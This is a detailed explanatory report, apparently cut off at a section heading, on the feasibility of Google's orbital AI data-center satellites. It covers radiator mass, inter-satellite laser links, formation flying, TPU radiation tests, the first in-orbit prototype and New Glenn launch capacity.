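The best evidence from hardware that has flown comes from the International Space Station. Its main cooling system has six radiators, each measuring 23.3 by 3.4 meters and weighing 1,123 kg. Together they can reject 70 kW of heat, or 96 kg of radiator per kilowatt. A smaller type that cools the equipment for the solar arrays weighs 741 kg and rejects up to 14 kW, or 53 kg per kilowatt. These weights exclude the pumps and ammonia tanks.

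Proposed radiators are far lighter. Turyshev assumes 5 kg per square meter in his main example, within a range of 2 to 10, and his figure includes structure and puncture protection. The lightest design is in *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025), which proposes hanging computing units along a long cable. Each unit would reject about 2 kW through a 5 kg radiator measuring 2 by 3 meters, which works out to less than 1 kg per square meter, below Turyshev's range.

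| Radiator | Status | Area per kW of heat | Mass per kW of heat | Mass for 100 kW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Station, main system | in use | 6.8 m² | 96 kg | 9.6 tons |
| Space Station, solar-array equipment | in use | 3.0 m² | 53 kg | 5.3 tons |
| Turyshev's main example | calculation | 2.0 m² of emitting surface | 10 kg | 1.0 ton |
| Gaalema and colleagues, radiator part only | concept | 2.9 m² | 7 kg | 0.7 tons |
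| *Tether-Based Architecture* | concept | 3.0 m² | 2.5 kg | 0.25 tons |

The comparison is a little unfair because the Space Station's radiators run cold. Their ammonia returns to the equipment at about 3°C, and the target temperature at the radiator outlet is −40°C. A surface at −40°C emits only a quarter as much heat as one at 57°C. If the main radiators could run at 57°C, the same hardware would reject at least twice as much heat, and the mass might fall below 50 kg per kilowatt. That would still be several times Turyshev's value, so matching it would require lighter construction as well as hotter chips.

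The radiator is only part of the cooling system. For a satellite that supplies 100 kW to its computers, Turyshev sets aside another 300 to 2,000 kg for packaging the computers and carrying their heat away. At the upper end, this equipment would weigh twice as much as the radiator in his example.

### Does heat make orbital data centers impractical?

The argument that heat is a serious obstacle to orbital data centers starts from the Space Station, whose main radiators weigh 6.7 tons and could not cool even one 100 kW rack. A large data center has thousands of racks, and in orbit each would need a big, fragile radiator that debris could puncture and no technician could repair.

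Defenders can answer that removing heat requires more area and mass but is physically possible. Turyshev's work supports this, although he doubts that orbital data centers can compete for most computing used on Earth unless launching and building satellites becomes very cheap. He treats cooling as a matter of geometry, mass, reliability and operations, and his equations give a radiator of fairly ordinary size.

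A single rack needs 90 square meters of radiator, which is manageable. Engineers have already folded, launched and opened panels almost that large, since each of the Space Station's six main radiators covers 79 square meters. The station needs six of them to shed less heat than the rack produces, mostly because they run much colder.

The objection about mass is harder to dismiss. The entire satellite is estimated to weigh roughly 4 tons. A radiator of Turyshev's type would make up a quarter of that, while one built like the station's main radiators would weigh more than twice the total. Google therefore needs a radiator much lighter than the station's, but the low mass figures for such radiators come from design studies, not flights at this power.

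A more powerful rack would need a larger radiator. A satellite carrying one of the 500 kW racks that Google's engineers have predicted would need about 450 square meters of radiator at 330 K, nearly the area of all six main radiators on the International Space Station. Google could avoid this by choosing a less powerful rack or running the chips below full power.

Heat already limits the first prototype, which can run its AI model for only 15 minutes at a time, Ruwitch reports. It presumably stores some of the heat in its structure and radiates it between runs. These pauses are sensible for a small test satellite, but a commercial one would lose valuable computing time.

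Punctures are also a concern because the risk grows with the radiator's area. If a radiator has a 90% chance of going five years without a leak, one twice as large with the same protection would have an 81% chance. Across ten satellites with the smaller radiator, the chance that none would leak is 35%. Engineers can divide a radiator into sections and use valves to close off a damaged one, as on the Space Station, but the valves and spare sections add weight. In the integrated design, a puncture would probably disable only one panel.

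Building more satellites does not in itself make cooling harder. Ten thousand satellites of 100 kW would need 0.9 square kilometers of radiator in total, but only 90 square meters each. A giant satellite with a central computer would be harder to cool because it would have to move heat over hundreds of meters.

Satellites that fly close together can, however, block one another's view of space. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues warn that designers of very dense formations would have to account for this. In their example, neighbors are 100 to 200 meters apart. At 100 meters, a satellite with the solar array and radiator described here would fill little more than 1% of its neighbor's view, so the effect would be small.

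## How would separate satellites work as one data center?

Google wants its satellites to fly 100 to 200 meters apart so that lasers can connect their chips into one computer. In such an optical link, one satellite encodes data in a beam of infrared light, and a telescope on the other collects the light.

A satellite with a full rack could probably run most current AI models on its own, but training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Google has tested a fast link in a laboratory but has not yet linked two satellites in orbit.

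### Why the chips need fast links

An AI model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it. Google lists 192 gigabytes of memory for each Ironwood chip, so a rack of 64 holds about 12 terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 1 to 2 terabytes, which leaves plenty of room for users' conversations.

Training the same model takes about 16 terabytes in a common setup, because the chips also store several working values for each parameter. That doesn't fit in one rack, and one rack would be far too slow, so developers spread the work over many racks. Each group of chips processes different examples and calculates how every parameter should change. All the groups then average their results before the next step.

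A rough calculation for two groups shows what a slow link would cost:

- A trillion parameters at 2 bytes each are 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which each group has to send at every step.
- At 100 gigabits per second, this takes 160 seconds. At 10 terabits per second, it takes 1.6 seconds.
- Over 100,000 steps, the slower link would spend about six months sending data and the faster one about two days.

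Agüera y Arcas and colleagues say commercial links between satellites carry 1 to 100 gigabits per second. Because each TPU in Google's data centers exchanges data with others at hundreds of gigabits per second, they conclude that a link between satellites should carry about 10 terabits per second. For comparison, the 64 chips in an Ironwood rack form a cube with four chips along each edge, and each face of the cube has 16 connections to other racks. If each connection ran at 600 gigabits per second, one face would carry 9.6 terabits per second.

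Distance also causes delay. Wang and colleagues consider satellites spaced evenly around an orbit 800 km high, about 4,900 km apart. Light takes 16.4 milliseconds to cross that gap, but only 6.7 microseconds to cross a formation 2 km wide. The difference matters most when several satellites share every layer of a model. A model with 80 layers and two exchanges per layer would need 160 exchanges for each token, which would take 2.6 seconds between the distant satellites and about a millisecond in the formation.

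Software could reduce the need for fast links. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues mention DiLoCo, a Google method in which groups of chips train separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. With 500 steps between exchanges, the 100-gigabit link in the calculation above would send data for only nine hours. But each group still needs enough memory for the whole model, so a trillion-parameter model would not fit on satellites with one Ironwood rack each. DiLoCo would suit smaller models, or clusters of satellites with fast links within each cluster and slower links between clusters.

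### Many wavelengths on one beam

Google's proposed link sends many wavelengths of infrared light along one beam, each carrying its own data. Data centers already do this in optical fibers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that 24 wavelengths at 400 gigabits per second each would carry 9.6 terabits per second, using equipment already on the market. Closer spacing of the wavelengths could raise this to 12.8 terabits per second.

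This equipment needs much more light than ordinary satellite links do. A laser beam spreads as it travels, and once it is much wider than the receiving telescope, the telescope catches only a small part of it. Doubling the distance doubles the beam's width and quadruples its area, so the telescope receives a quarter of the power. For a 5-watt laser and telescopes 10 cm across, the study's figures give:

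received power = 1.6 microwatts × (5,000 km / distance)²

At 5,000 km, the beam is at least 190 meters wide and the telescope collects 1.6 microwatts, far less than the total of about 240 microwatts that the 24 wavelengths need. At 300 km, the formula gives 444 microwatts, which is enough with some margin.

Beals wrote in 2025 that the satellites would have to be kilometers apart or less to receive enough power. The revised version of the study, from 2026, is much less strict and puts the limit for 24 wavelengths at about 300 km. **A link of about 10 terabits per second therefore does not require satellites to fly a few hundred meters apart.**

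Flying the satellites closer together would reduce delay and allow parallel beams. Below about 5 km, a narrower beam is enough, so several small telescopes can fit in the space of one large one. Coming closer adds little power at that range, because a beam from a 10 cm telescope hardly spreads. The table's capacities for parallel beams are 9.6 terabits multiplied by the number of beams.

| Link | Distance | Capacity per second | Delay one way |
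|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink laser | up to 5,400 km | 0.1 terabits | 18 milliseconds |
| One beam, 24 wavelengths | up to 300 km | 9.6 terabits | 1 millisecond |
| Four parallel beams | up to 1.25 km | 38 terabits | 4 microseconds |
| Sixteen parallel beams | up to 0.32 km | 154 terabits | 1 microsecond |

The links would also use some of the satellite's electricity. A 400-gigabit transceiver, a device that sends and receives, draws roughly 20 watts, so 24 of them need about half a kilowatt. A satellite with eight such links would use around 4 kW for them, or 4% of the illustrative 100 kW.

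### What the bench test covered

Google's team sent 800 gigabits per second each way between a single pair of transceivers, or 1.6 terabits per second in total. They used off-the-shelf parts and sent the light across a short open path instead of through a fiber. The speed in each direction was eight times that of the fastest commercial satellite links, but a twelfth of the 9.6 terabits per second that Google wants from one beam.

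The test supports the idea that ordinary data-center transceivers can work without a fiber, but the harder problems remain. A beam hardly spreads over the test's short path, so the test gives little indication of how much power would arrive from a distant satellite. Google has not reported a test with all 24 wavelengths or with parallel beams. The transceivers will also have to survive launch, vacuum and radiation.

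Aiming the beam is also difficult. Over 5 km, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues want it to wander by no more than 5 mm, an angle of about one millionth of a radian. They point out that commercial laser terminals already aim this well over thousands of kilometers. But Google's satellites would have very large solar arrays, which could shake the telescopes whenever a satellite turned or fired a thruster.

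### The formation of 81 satellites

One very large satellite would need no laser links between its chips. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue against this design because robots or astronauts would have to assemble it in orbit, it would need a heavier structure, and it would have more trouble avoiding collisions. Wang and colleagues add that the operator of a formation can replace a failed or outdated satellite and leave the rest in place.

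Google's example has 81 satellites in a square grid, all within 1 km of a central satellite. With 64 TPUs each, they would carry 5,184 in total, a little over half as many as a full Ironwood group on the ground. At the estimated 4 tons each, they would weigh 324 tons, more than seven full New Glenn loads.

The satellites cannot simply hold fixed positions around the central one, because each follows its own orbit around the Earth. Google's design gives them all the same orbital period but makes their orbits very slightly elliptical. At the low point of its orbit, a satellite moves a little faster than the central one and pulls ahead. At the high point, it moves more slowly and falls back. Seen from the central satellite, it travels around an ellipse twice as long as it is high, once per orbit and without using fuel:

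height difference = −(R/2) cos(2πt/T)

distance ahead = R sin(2πt/T)

Here R is the satellite's greatest distance from the center, t is the time and T is the orbital period of 98 minutes. The distance between the two satellites cycles between R/2 and R twice per orbit. For the outermost satellites, it varies between 500 meters and 1 km. The same rule applies to any two neighbors, so the distance between them varies between about 100 and 200 meters. They move at around 0.1 meters per second relative to each other.

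All 81 satellites lie in the plane of the orbit. Sunlight reaches a dawn-dusk orbit from the side, so the satellites do not shade one another. However, a nearby satellite can block the laser link to one behind it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that the satellites could also swing in and out of the plane once per orbit to improve the links or make the formation safer. Wang and colleagues say the best network layout for such formations is largely unexplored.

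Pointing the telescopes may conflict with cooling. If a satellite keeps the same orientation relative to the stars, each neighbor stays within about 20 degrees of a fixed direction. But if the satellite turns once per orbit to keep its radiator edge-on to the Earth, its neighbors appear to circle around it, and its telescopes would have to turn through a full circle every orbit without losing the beam.

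### Keeping the satellites in place

Two forces disturb the formation most. The Earth's bulge pulls slightly differently on each satellite, which slowly distorts the grid. The thin air at 650 km slows some satellites more than others, and solar activity makes this drag hard to predict. The Moon's pull matters much less because it is nearly the same on every satellite.

Google can compensate for most of the bulge's effect in advance by changing the ellipse's proportions from 2:1 to 2:1.0037. According to a calculation that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call simplistic, correcting the remaining drift of a satellite 1 km from the center would then require a speed change of less than 3 meters per second a year, or 15 meters per second over five years. A 4-ton satellite with a typical electric thruster would use about 4 kg of propellant for the five years of corrections. Correcting for drag and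 errors would require additional propellant.

Holding the satellites precisely in position is likely to be harder than carrying enough fuel. If a satellite's average altitude is 1 meter too high, it falls behind by about 9 meters per orbit, or nearly 140 meters a day. That is roughly the distance to its neighbor, so an uncorrected error could lead to a collision within a day or so.

The proposed control system would plan corrections for the whole formation together:

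1. It collects the position and motion of every satellite.
2. It simulates their orbits, including the bulge, drag and smaller forces.
3. It calculates a score for how far the formation departs from its intended shape.
4. It works backward through the simulation to find how each thruster firing would change the score, and adjusts the plan to improve it.

Developers train neural networks by working backward in the same way, so Google can use its existing machine-learning software for this. The simulation has to be accurate, because any force it leaves out causes unexpected drift.

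Satellites have flown this close before, though not in such numbers. The German radar satellites TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X began flying a few hundred meters apart in 2010. Operators have only one distance to control with two satellites, while a grid of 81 has more than 250 pairs of neighbors. A satellite that loses power or control also remains among the others until it drifts out.

### The link to the ground

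Sending text answers to users takes very little bandwidth. A model that writes 100 tokens per second for one user produces about 3 kilobits per second, so a link of 10 gigabits per second could in principle carry text for three million users. A 10,000 km route through relay satellites adds 33 milliseconds each way, which hardly matters for an answer that takes several seconds to write.

Large files are harder to send. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite NASA's TBIRD mission, which sent data to the ground by laser at 200 gigabits per second in 2023. At that speed, a terabyte takes 40 seconds, compared with 10 hours over the radio link of a typical imaging satellite. But clouds block lasers, air turbulence distorts the beam, and the ground telescope has to track a satellite that crosses the sky in minutes.

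An operator can work around clouds by placing ground stations in different climates. If each site were cloudy 40% of the time, independently of the others, three sites would all be cloudy at once 6% of the time, and five sites 1%. But the satellite would need to have every station in view, or send the data through other satellites first.

Training depends much less on the ground link than on the links between satellites. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens is about 60 terabytes, which would take 40 minutes to send up at TBIRD's speed, though video collections would be far larger. Google could also load the data before launch. Once the data was aboard, the satellites would need little contact with the ground until they sent down the finished model.

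| Job | Links between satellites | Link to the ground |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with a model that fits in one rack | not needed | little data, but always available |
| Overnight work, such as summarizing an archive | not needed | can wait for the next contact |
| Live translation or gaming | not needed for small models | always available, with very short delay |
| Training a large model | about 10 terabits per second or more | much data at the start, then little |

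The first rack-sized satellites are therefore best suited to jobs that can wait. Those jobs don't need satellites flying in formation or a ground station always in view.

### Computing near users or in clusters

Wang and colleagues propose putting computers on some of the communications satellites that relay users' requests, to handle small, urgent jobs such as translation and navigation. Requests that need a larger model would go by laser to a gateway satellite in a dawn-dusk cluster.

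The researchers simulated 640 communications satellites and 20 clusters of 16 satellites, with a rack of Nvidia chips on each cluster satellite. With a million users, tokens arrived sooner from the communications satellites than from the clusters, provided that one in ten communications satellites carried computers. With five million users, the clusters were fast enough for most people to chat, while the communications satellites were fast enough for only about 32%.

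The simulation is reasonable evidence for having both, but weaker evidence for formation flight. The 70-billion-parameter model it uses would easily fit on a single satellite, and it treats each satellite's speed as depending only on that satellite's chips and users. The clusters also have 320 racks, whereas using one in ten of the communications satellites provides only 64. Much of the clusters' advantage at high demand may come from having more computers and steadier sunlight.

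### The 2027 link test and the 2029 flight

According to Rojas, Google now plans to launch two more satellites in 2027 to test the connection between them, which would make three prototypes instead of the original two. Planet says the two spacecraft are meant to fly in tandem with fast links between them, and Google also wants them to share AI work.

A successful test would show things that a bench test could not, including that the satellites can find each other with narrow beams and hold the link as they move. It would show less about how a large cluster would work. If the new satellites carry four TPUs each, like the first one, the shared job would run on eight chips, and each satellite would link to only one neighbor.

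Reuters and EconoTimes don't mention lasers or formation flight for the 2029 satellites. Google will probably include laser links, because its design depends on them and one rocket will release all the satellites into nearly the same orbit.

A tight formation is less certain. Google could instead let the satellites follow one another along the same orbit, tens of kilometers apart. Google calculates that at that distance they could still exchange nearly 10 terabits per second, with a delay of about a tenth of a millisecond, and would have much more time to correct an error.

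## What have radiation tests and the first satellite shown?

Google has tested its TPUs in a proton beam on the ground and, since October 2026, on a small satellite. In the beam, one chip survived 20 times the radiation dose that Google expects over five years in orbit, but single protons caused errors that the hardware did not detect.

The satellite has run an AI model and sent back the model's answers, which is good evidence that the chips can survive a launch and work in space. However, the satellite runs one chip for only 15 to 20 minutes at a time, which is too little to measure how often errors occur.

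### How radiation harms a chip

Some radiation damage builds up over years. Protons and other particles knock electrons loose as they pass through a chip, and some of the resulting positive charge stays trapped in the insulating layers. This charge gradually changes the voltage at which the transistors switch, until they leak current or stop working. Engineers measure the exposure as the total ionizing dose, in rad.

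A single particle can also cause a fault in an instant. It leaves a dense track of free charge, and if the track crosses a memory cell, it can change a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse, which is called a bit flip. The cell is undamaged and works normally once the chip writes new data to it. A particle that hits the control circuits can make the chip freeze or restart. In the worst case, called latch-up, the particle opens a path for a large current that can burn out the chip unless the power goes off quickly.

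Memory usually has an error-correcting code that helps protect it against bit flips. The code adds a few extra bits to each block of data and can typically repair one flipped bit and detect two. The circuits that do the calculations have less protection. A flip there can produce a wrong number without warning, which engineers call silent data corruption.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that chips used to become less sensitive to single particles as manufacturers made transistors smaller, but that this trend stops at the 5-nanometer generation, so newer chips are not necessarily safer.

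### Why silent errors matter more in training

The damage depends on which bit flips. AI chips often store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16. Flipping the last bit of the number 0.5 changes it to 0.504, which hardly matters, but flipping the first bit of its exponent changes it to about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

When a model answers users, a wrong number normally affects only one answer. It may change a few words, ruin the answer or make no visible difference. The next request starts again from the stored parameters, which the memory's error correction protects.

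In training, a wrong number can enter the model's parameters. Groups of chips average their results at every step, so one chip's error spreads to the others and affects every later step. A huge error makes the training visibly fail, so developers can spot it and go back to a saved copy. A moderate error is more dangerous because it might make the model worse without anyone noticing.

Developers can have two chips do the same calculation and compare the results, but this halves the useful capacity. Because most of the work is multiplying grids of numbers, another method can catch errors with less extra computation. The chip can separately calculate what each column of the result should add up to, and a different total reveals an error.

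### The proton-beam test

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues tested Trillium, the TPU generation before Ironwood, and the server that controls it. They used 67-million-electronvolt protons from a cyclotron, a circular particle accelerator, at the University of California, Davis. The beam was 8 cm wide, so it covered both the processor and its memory.

The chip could not run at full power without its main heatsink, so the team aimed the beam from below. The protons passed through the case, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board, which slowed them. The team used radiation-sensitive film to confirm that most of them still reached the chip.

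During the exposure, the team ran three kinds of software:

- tests that wrote patterns to the memory and read them back;
- calculations that used the memory very little;
- a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, as a realistic job.

Google estimates that a chip behind 10 mm of aluminum would absorb 150 rad a year, which adds up to 750 rad over five years. The beam would deliver that dose in 45 seconds at its highest intensity and in about six hours at its lowest.

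The memory tests were the first to show irregularities, after 2,000 rad, nearly three times the five-year dose. The other tests still ran correctly at 15,000 rad, the highest dose the team tried, and the accumulated dose caused no permanent failures.

Those margins depend on the shielding, which is heavy. Covering every side of a box the size of a server rack with 10 mm of aluminum would take about 230 kg, although the satellite's own structure could provide some of the shielding.

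Single particles caused errors at far lower doses. The first column of figures below comes from the test. The other columns convert those figures to rates in orbit, at 150 rad a year, for a rack with 64 TPUs and an assumed 16 control servers.

| Event | Average dose between events | Rate for one unit | Rate for a rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent error in a TPU | 17 rad | 9 a year | one every 15 to 16 hours |
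| Memory error the code cannot correct | 44 rad | 3 a year | one every 40 hours |
| Crash of a TPU | 5,000 rad | one in 33 years | 2 a year |
| Crash of a control server | 450 rad for the processor, 400 rad for its memory | one every 17 months | about one a month |

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues calculate that a chip giving one answer per second would make a silent error in roughly one of every 3 million answers. They think this rate is probably acceptable for running a model, but want further study of how such errors affect training.

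Silent errors are more likely in long jobs. An AI agent that kept a whole rack busy for ten hours would have nearly a 50% chance of at least one. In Google's example formation of 81 satellites with 5,184 TPUs, an error would occur every 11 or 12 minutes. Silent errors also happen in data centers on Earth, but a training run in that formation would need a reliable way to catch them.

### What the beam could not show

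Only one chip received the full 15,000 rad. Chips of the same design vary, so one chip's survival is little evidence of how the weakest of the 64 in a rack would fare. The twentyfold margin offsets some of this uncertainty, but the memory's margin is much smaller.

The beam also contained only protons, while cosmic rays include some heavier nuclei, such as iron. An iron nucleus deposits nearly 700 times as much energy along its path as a proton at the same speed. These nuclei are rare, but they are more likely than protons to cause latch-up, and a proton beam cannot fully reproduce their effect. Google would need a test with heavy ions to rule out latch-up.

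The chip absorbed in minutes or hours the radiation dose it would absorb over years in orbit. This can make a test too harsh, because some trapped charge leaks away with time. But some components degrade more when the same dose arrives slowly.

Radiation in orbit is also uneven. Much of the proton dose arrives as the satellite crosses the South Atlantic, and a solar storm can raise the error rate for days. The average rates in the table therefore understate the error rate during these periods. The South Atlantic crossings are at least predictable, so an operator could pause training during them.

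The 2029 satellites may carry a different chip. Ironwood has six times as much memory as Trillium. If memory errors increased in proportion, a rack would have an uncorrectable error about every 7 hours instead of every 40.

### The first satellite

Google's fridge-sized prototype carries four TPUs and generates up to 1 kW, according to *Google’s Suncatcher satellite runs Gemma 4 in orbit and writes a haiku* (Stanciuc, 2026).

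Before the launch, engineers shook the satellite along all three axes to imitate the rocket's vibration. They also tested it in a vacuum chamber that reproduces the temperatures of space. Rojas reports that a spacecraft experiences up to 10 times the force of gravity during the roughly 10-minute ride to orbit, and that individual components such as the TPUs can experience 50 to 100 times the force of gravity.

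The satellite is in a sun-synchronous orbit. Information Age's *Pings in space* (2026) gives its altitude as 800 km, but this needs confirmation because the article is imprecise about other details, such as how many satellites will follow. At 800 km, the satellite would probably receive more radiation than at the 650 km in Google's study, because the inner radiation belt strengthens with altitude.

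Google wants to learn how well the chips withstand launch, heat and radiation, and hopes to operate the satellite for a year. Ruwitch reports that Beals called it "a very minimal test".

The satellite can use only one of its four TPUs at a time. Stanciuc, citing TechCrunch, attributes this to limited power and says each run can last about 20 minutes. Ruwitch says 15 minutes and gives heat as the reason. Both explanations may be right, because all the electricity the chip uses turns into heat. A Google DeepMind employee who works on the model said it ran on stored solar energy, so the satellite probably both cools down and recharges its battery between runs.

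### What the haiku demonstrates

Engineers spent about three weeks checking the satellite's systems. In the last week of October, they sent it a request as it passed over a ground station. They asked Gemma 4, a Google model already on board, to write a haiku from the point of view of a TPU orbiting the Earth. The reply arrived as the satellite flew over Svalbard:

"Blue marble below / Data streams in silent grace / Starlight feeds my core."

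The team then asked for limericks and for reports on the satellite's systems. Beals called the first response the project's "Hello World" milestone, after the short message programmers traditionally use to test a new system.

The comparison is fair because, to produce the poem, the TPU, its memory, the control server, the power supply and the radio all had to work after a rocket launch and several weeks in space. A failure in any of them would have been a serious setback.

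The haiku came from a single chip during a short run, so it provides no evidence about continuous operation, laser links or cost, and very little about radiation. Information Age overstates this result when it says Google has "confirmed the viability of running large-scale AI data centres in space".

The satellite may not reveal much about radiation errors even after a year. If it ran one TPU for 20 minutes of every orbit of about 100 minutes, Google would expect only about two silent errors in a year at the rate from the beam test. The chance of seeing none would be one in six, so a year without errors would not prove that the estimate was too high. With similar shielding, each chip would also absorb only 150 rad in the year, far below the dose at which the memory showed irregularities in the beam test.

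The flight should be more informative about heat, which affects the chip on every run. It could also expose faults in ordinary parts such as connectors and power converters.

At the end of October, a Google spokesperson said the satellite was working normally. By early December, it had been in orbit for about nine weeks. News coverage of the haiku does not include measured temperatures, error counts or total running time, the results that would matter most for designing a larger satellite.

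### How the plan for two prototypes changed

Google's original mission was to test both the chips and the laser links with two prototypes due by early 2027, according to Satellite Today's *Google Targets In-Space Computing With ‘Project Suncatcher’ Moonshot* (2025).

Google has since divided this work between two launches. The satellite now in orbit tests only the chips and launched a few months before the original deadline. Two more satellites, due in 2027, will test the laser links. They will also generate more power, according to a TechCrunch article quoted in Slashdot's *Google's First Data Center Satellite Is Online and Writing Poetry* (2026). Their launch depends on how well the first satellite's TPUs perform.

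The new order is sensible because Google can fix problems with the chips before it launches the pair, but the change may delay the link test. The reports give only 2027 as the launch date, which could be well after the early-2027 date in the original plan.

### Other AI hardware in orbit

Google's claim to a first covers only TPUs. In November 2025, the startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) widely used in AI data centers. Ruwitch writes that the satellite ran a version of Google's Gemini model, while Information Age says the model was Gemma. Gemma is more likely, because Google lets anyone download Gemma but not Gemini.

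Smaller AI systems have worked in orbit for years. The European Space Agency's Φ-sat-1, described by Li and colleagues, used AI to discard cloudy images before sending the rest to the ground. The computer company HPE has run commercial servers on the International Space Station. Astronauts can attend to computers there, so those servers are a poor guide to how long an unattended rack would last.

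In April 2026, Loft Orbital's YAM-9 satellite used Google's Gemma 3 model to find areas of interest in response to requests in ordinary language. AI Brief's *Satellite runs a vision-language model to find targets on orbit* (2026) calls this the first reported use in orbit of a model that handles both images and text. The satellite could select useful images without waiting for analysts on the ground.

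An August 2026 paper by Li and colleagues offers the most useful experience for operators of such satellites. It draws on Chinese research satellites that carry ordinary commercial computing hardware. Heat and energy limited computing on BUPT-1, as they did on Google's prototype.

On BUPT-2, the researchers tested a system for updating software after launch. It sends only the changed parts of a program, rebuilds the program on board and can return to the old version if something goes wrong. It cut the time needed to send an update by 57% on average and by 91% at best, and every update was correct. This is encouraging because an operator who cannot visit the hardware depends on software repairs.

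In another case, heat interrupted a model working on images and text. A language model keeps temporary data about the conversation so far. If the chip shuts down, the model loses this data and has to start again. Li and colleagues conclude that the software must be able to save unfinished work and resume it later. Google's prototype would need the same ability for any job longer than 20 minutes.

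Together, these missions are strong evidence that modern AI chips can work in space, but they don't show that a large number of them can run there continuously for years.

### From one chip to a rack

The table compares the prototype with the illustrative 100 kW satellite.

| | Prototype | Satellite with a full rack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPUs on board | 4 | 64 | 16 times |
| TPUs running at once | 1 | 64 | 64 times |
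| Electrical power | up to 1 kW | 100 kW | 100 times |
| Length of a run | 15 to 20 minutes | continuous | |

The two satellites differ more in useful work than in any single row of the table. If the prototype completed one 20-minute run per orbit, the larger satellite would provide about 300 times as many chip-hours, and each chip would probably be faster.

A full rack running continuously has no pauses to cool down, so it must shed heat as fast as it produces it. Its 64 chips must also exchange data constantly, so a fault in one can stop a job that uses all of them.

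The two satellites planned for 2027 could narrow the gap, depending on how much power they generate. Even if they generate ten times as much as the prototype, the 2029 launch would still require another tenfold increase.

### Parts that nobody can replace

In a data center on the ground, a technician can replace a failed TPU. Brandon Lucia, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, told NPR that such maintenance is 10 or perhaps 100 times as costly and complex in orbit.

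Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call extra hardware the simplest solution. The number of spare chips needed depends on the failure rate, which nobody yet knows for TPUs in orbit. The table shows the average result over five years for three possible failure rates.

| TPUs that fail each year | Still working out of 64 | TPUs needed at launch to have 64 left |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 61 | 67 |
| 5% | 50 | 83 |
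| 10% | 38 | 108 |

Experience on the ground suggests that the higher rates are possible. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia GPUs, faulty GPUs and their memory interrupted training 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to about 9% of the GPUs failing each year, although a restart probably fixed some of them. Google can reduce early failures by running the chips for weeks before launch and replacing any that break.

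Spare chips can stay switched off until the satellite needs them, so they add weight but use little power. Connecting them is harder because the cube of chips in an Ironwood rack has fixed connections, and a dead chip leaves a gap. The satellite would need extra connections to bring in a spare, or software that can work around the gap. If one server controls four TPUs, its failure would disable all four.

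A failure in shared equipment is a greater danger than the failure of a single chip. A failed pump, power converter or radio could end the mission even if every TPU still worked. Designers can install two of each, but this adds more weight.

Google could also accept a gradual loss of capacity. AI chips become outdated so quickly that many owners would want to replace them after about five years even if they still worked. A satellite with 50 of its 64 TPUs working at the end of its life might still be useful for answering users' requests, provided it could divide the work among the remaining chips.

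Google will have little experience to guide it when it decides how much spare hardware to include. If the prototype lasts its planned year, it will finish in October 2027, about 15 months before the launch window for the New Glenn mission opens. Google cannot have five years of data on TPUs in orbit before October 2031.

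## Can New Glenn fly this mission in early 2029?

New Glenn is big enough to launch several rack-sized satellites at once if each weighs less than about 9 metric tons. A launch in early 2029 is more doubtful. The rocket has flown three times and left a customer's satellite in the wrong orbit on the third flight. In May 2026, another New Glenn exploded during a test and wrecked much of the only pad the rocket can use.

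Blue Origin hopes to fly New Glenn again in January 2027, about two years before Google's launch window opens. A launch in 2029 is plausible, but launching in the first quarter would probably require New Glenn to fly more often than other heavy rockets did at the same age.

### The rocket

New Glenn has two stages. The first stage, or booster, has seven BE-4 engines that burn liquefied natural gas with liquid oxygen. Blue Origin says their combined thrust is over 3.8 million pounds, enough to hold up about 1,700 metric tons. The booster separates after about three minutes and lands on a ship named Jacklyn so that Blue Origin can reuse it.

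The second stage takes the satellites the rest of the way to orbit. Its two BE-3U engines burn liquid hydrogen, which gives more speed per kilogram of fuel. Blue Origin does not recover this stage, so every flight needs a new one.

The satellites travel inside the fairing, a nose cone that shields them from the air during the climb. New Glenn's fairing is 7 meters wide, compared with a little over 5 meters for most competing rockets. The extra room would make it easier to fit large folded solar arrays and radiators.

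### How much can it carry to a sun-synchronous orbit?

New Glenn can carry less than its advertised 45 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit at 650 km, because it has to reach a higher speed with the same amount of fuel. The rocket equation gives a rough idea of the loss:

Δv = v × ln[(F + S + L) / (S + L)]

Here Δv is the speed that the second stage adds, and v is the speed of its exhaust, about 4.4 km per second for a hydrogen engine. F is the mass of the fuel and oxygen, S is the mass of the empty stage and L is the load. Assume that F is 175 tons and S is 25 tons, which are guesses for a stage of this size:

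- With a load of 45 tons, the stage adds 5.5 km per second.
- Flying toward the pole instead of due east takes another 0.5 km per second.
- Climbing from about 200 km to 650 km takes roughly 0.25 km per second.
- To add 6.25 km per second in total, the stage can carry only about 31 tons.

Other reasonable guesses for the stage give 29 to 32 tons. The larger version of Europe's Ariane 6 carries roughly 21.5 tons to low orbit and 15.5 tons to a sun-synchronous orbit. The same ratio would give New Glenn 32 tons, at the top of that range.

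The real limit in 2029 could be lower. Blue Origin planned to carry 48 Amazon internet satellites on the flight that the explosion prevented. Amazon has not published their mass, but they probably weigh a little under 600 kg each, so the load would have been less than 30 tons. If that was about the most the rocket can lift today, it could carry closer to 20 tons to Google's orbit. But the load may have been below the limit, either because Blue Origin was cautious or because the satellites filled the fairing first.

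### Florida or California

All three New Glenn flights left from Launch Complex 36 at Cape Canaveral in Florida. Blue Origin also plans to launch from Vandenberg Space Force Base in California, which suits the mission's orbit because a rocket can fly south from there over open ocean.

A rocket leaving Florida has to head out over the Atlantic and then turn south along the coast, which uses extra fuel. SpaceX has shown that the route is practical by flying it since 2020, including to sun-synchronous orbit.

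Google's mission will probably leave from Florida, because a new pad in California would still need construction, environmental approval and a first launch by early 2029. Blue Origin leased Launch Complex 36 in Florida in 2015 and first launched New Glenn from it in 2025, though the rocket caused much of that delay. New Glenn has never flown toward the poles, so Blue Origin would want to try the southern route from Florida before Google's flight, or accept some additional risk.

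### How many satellites would fit?

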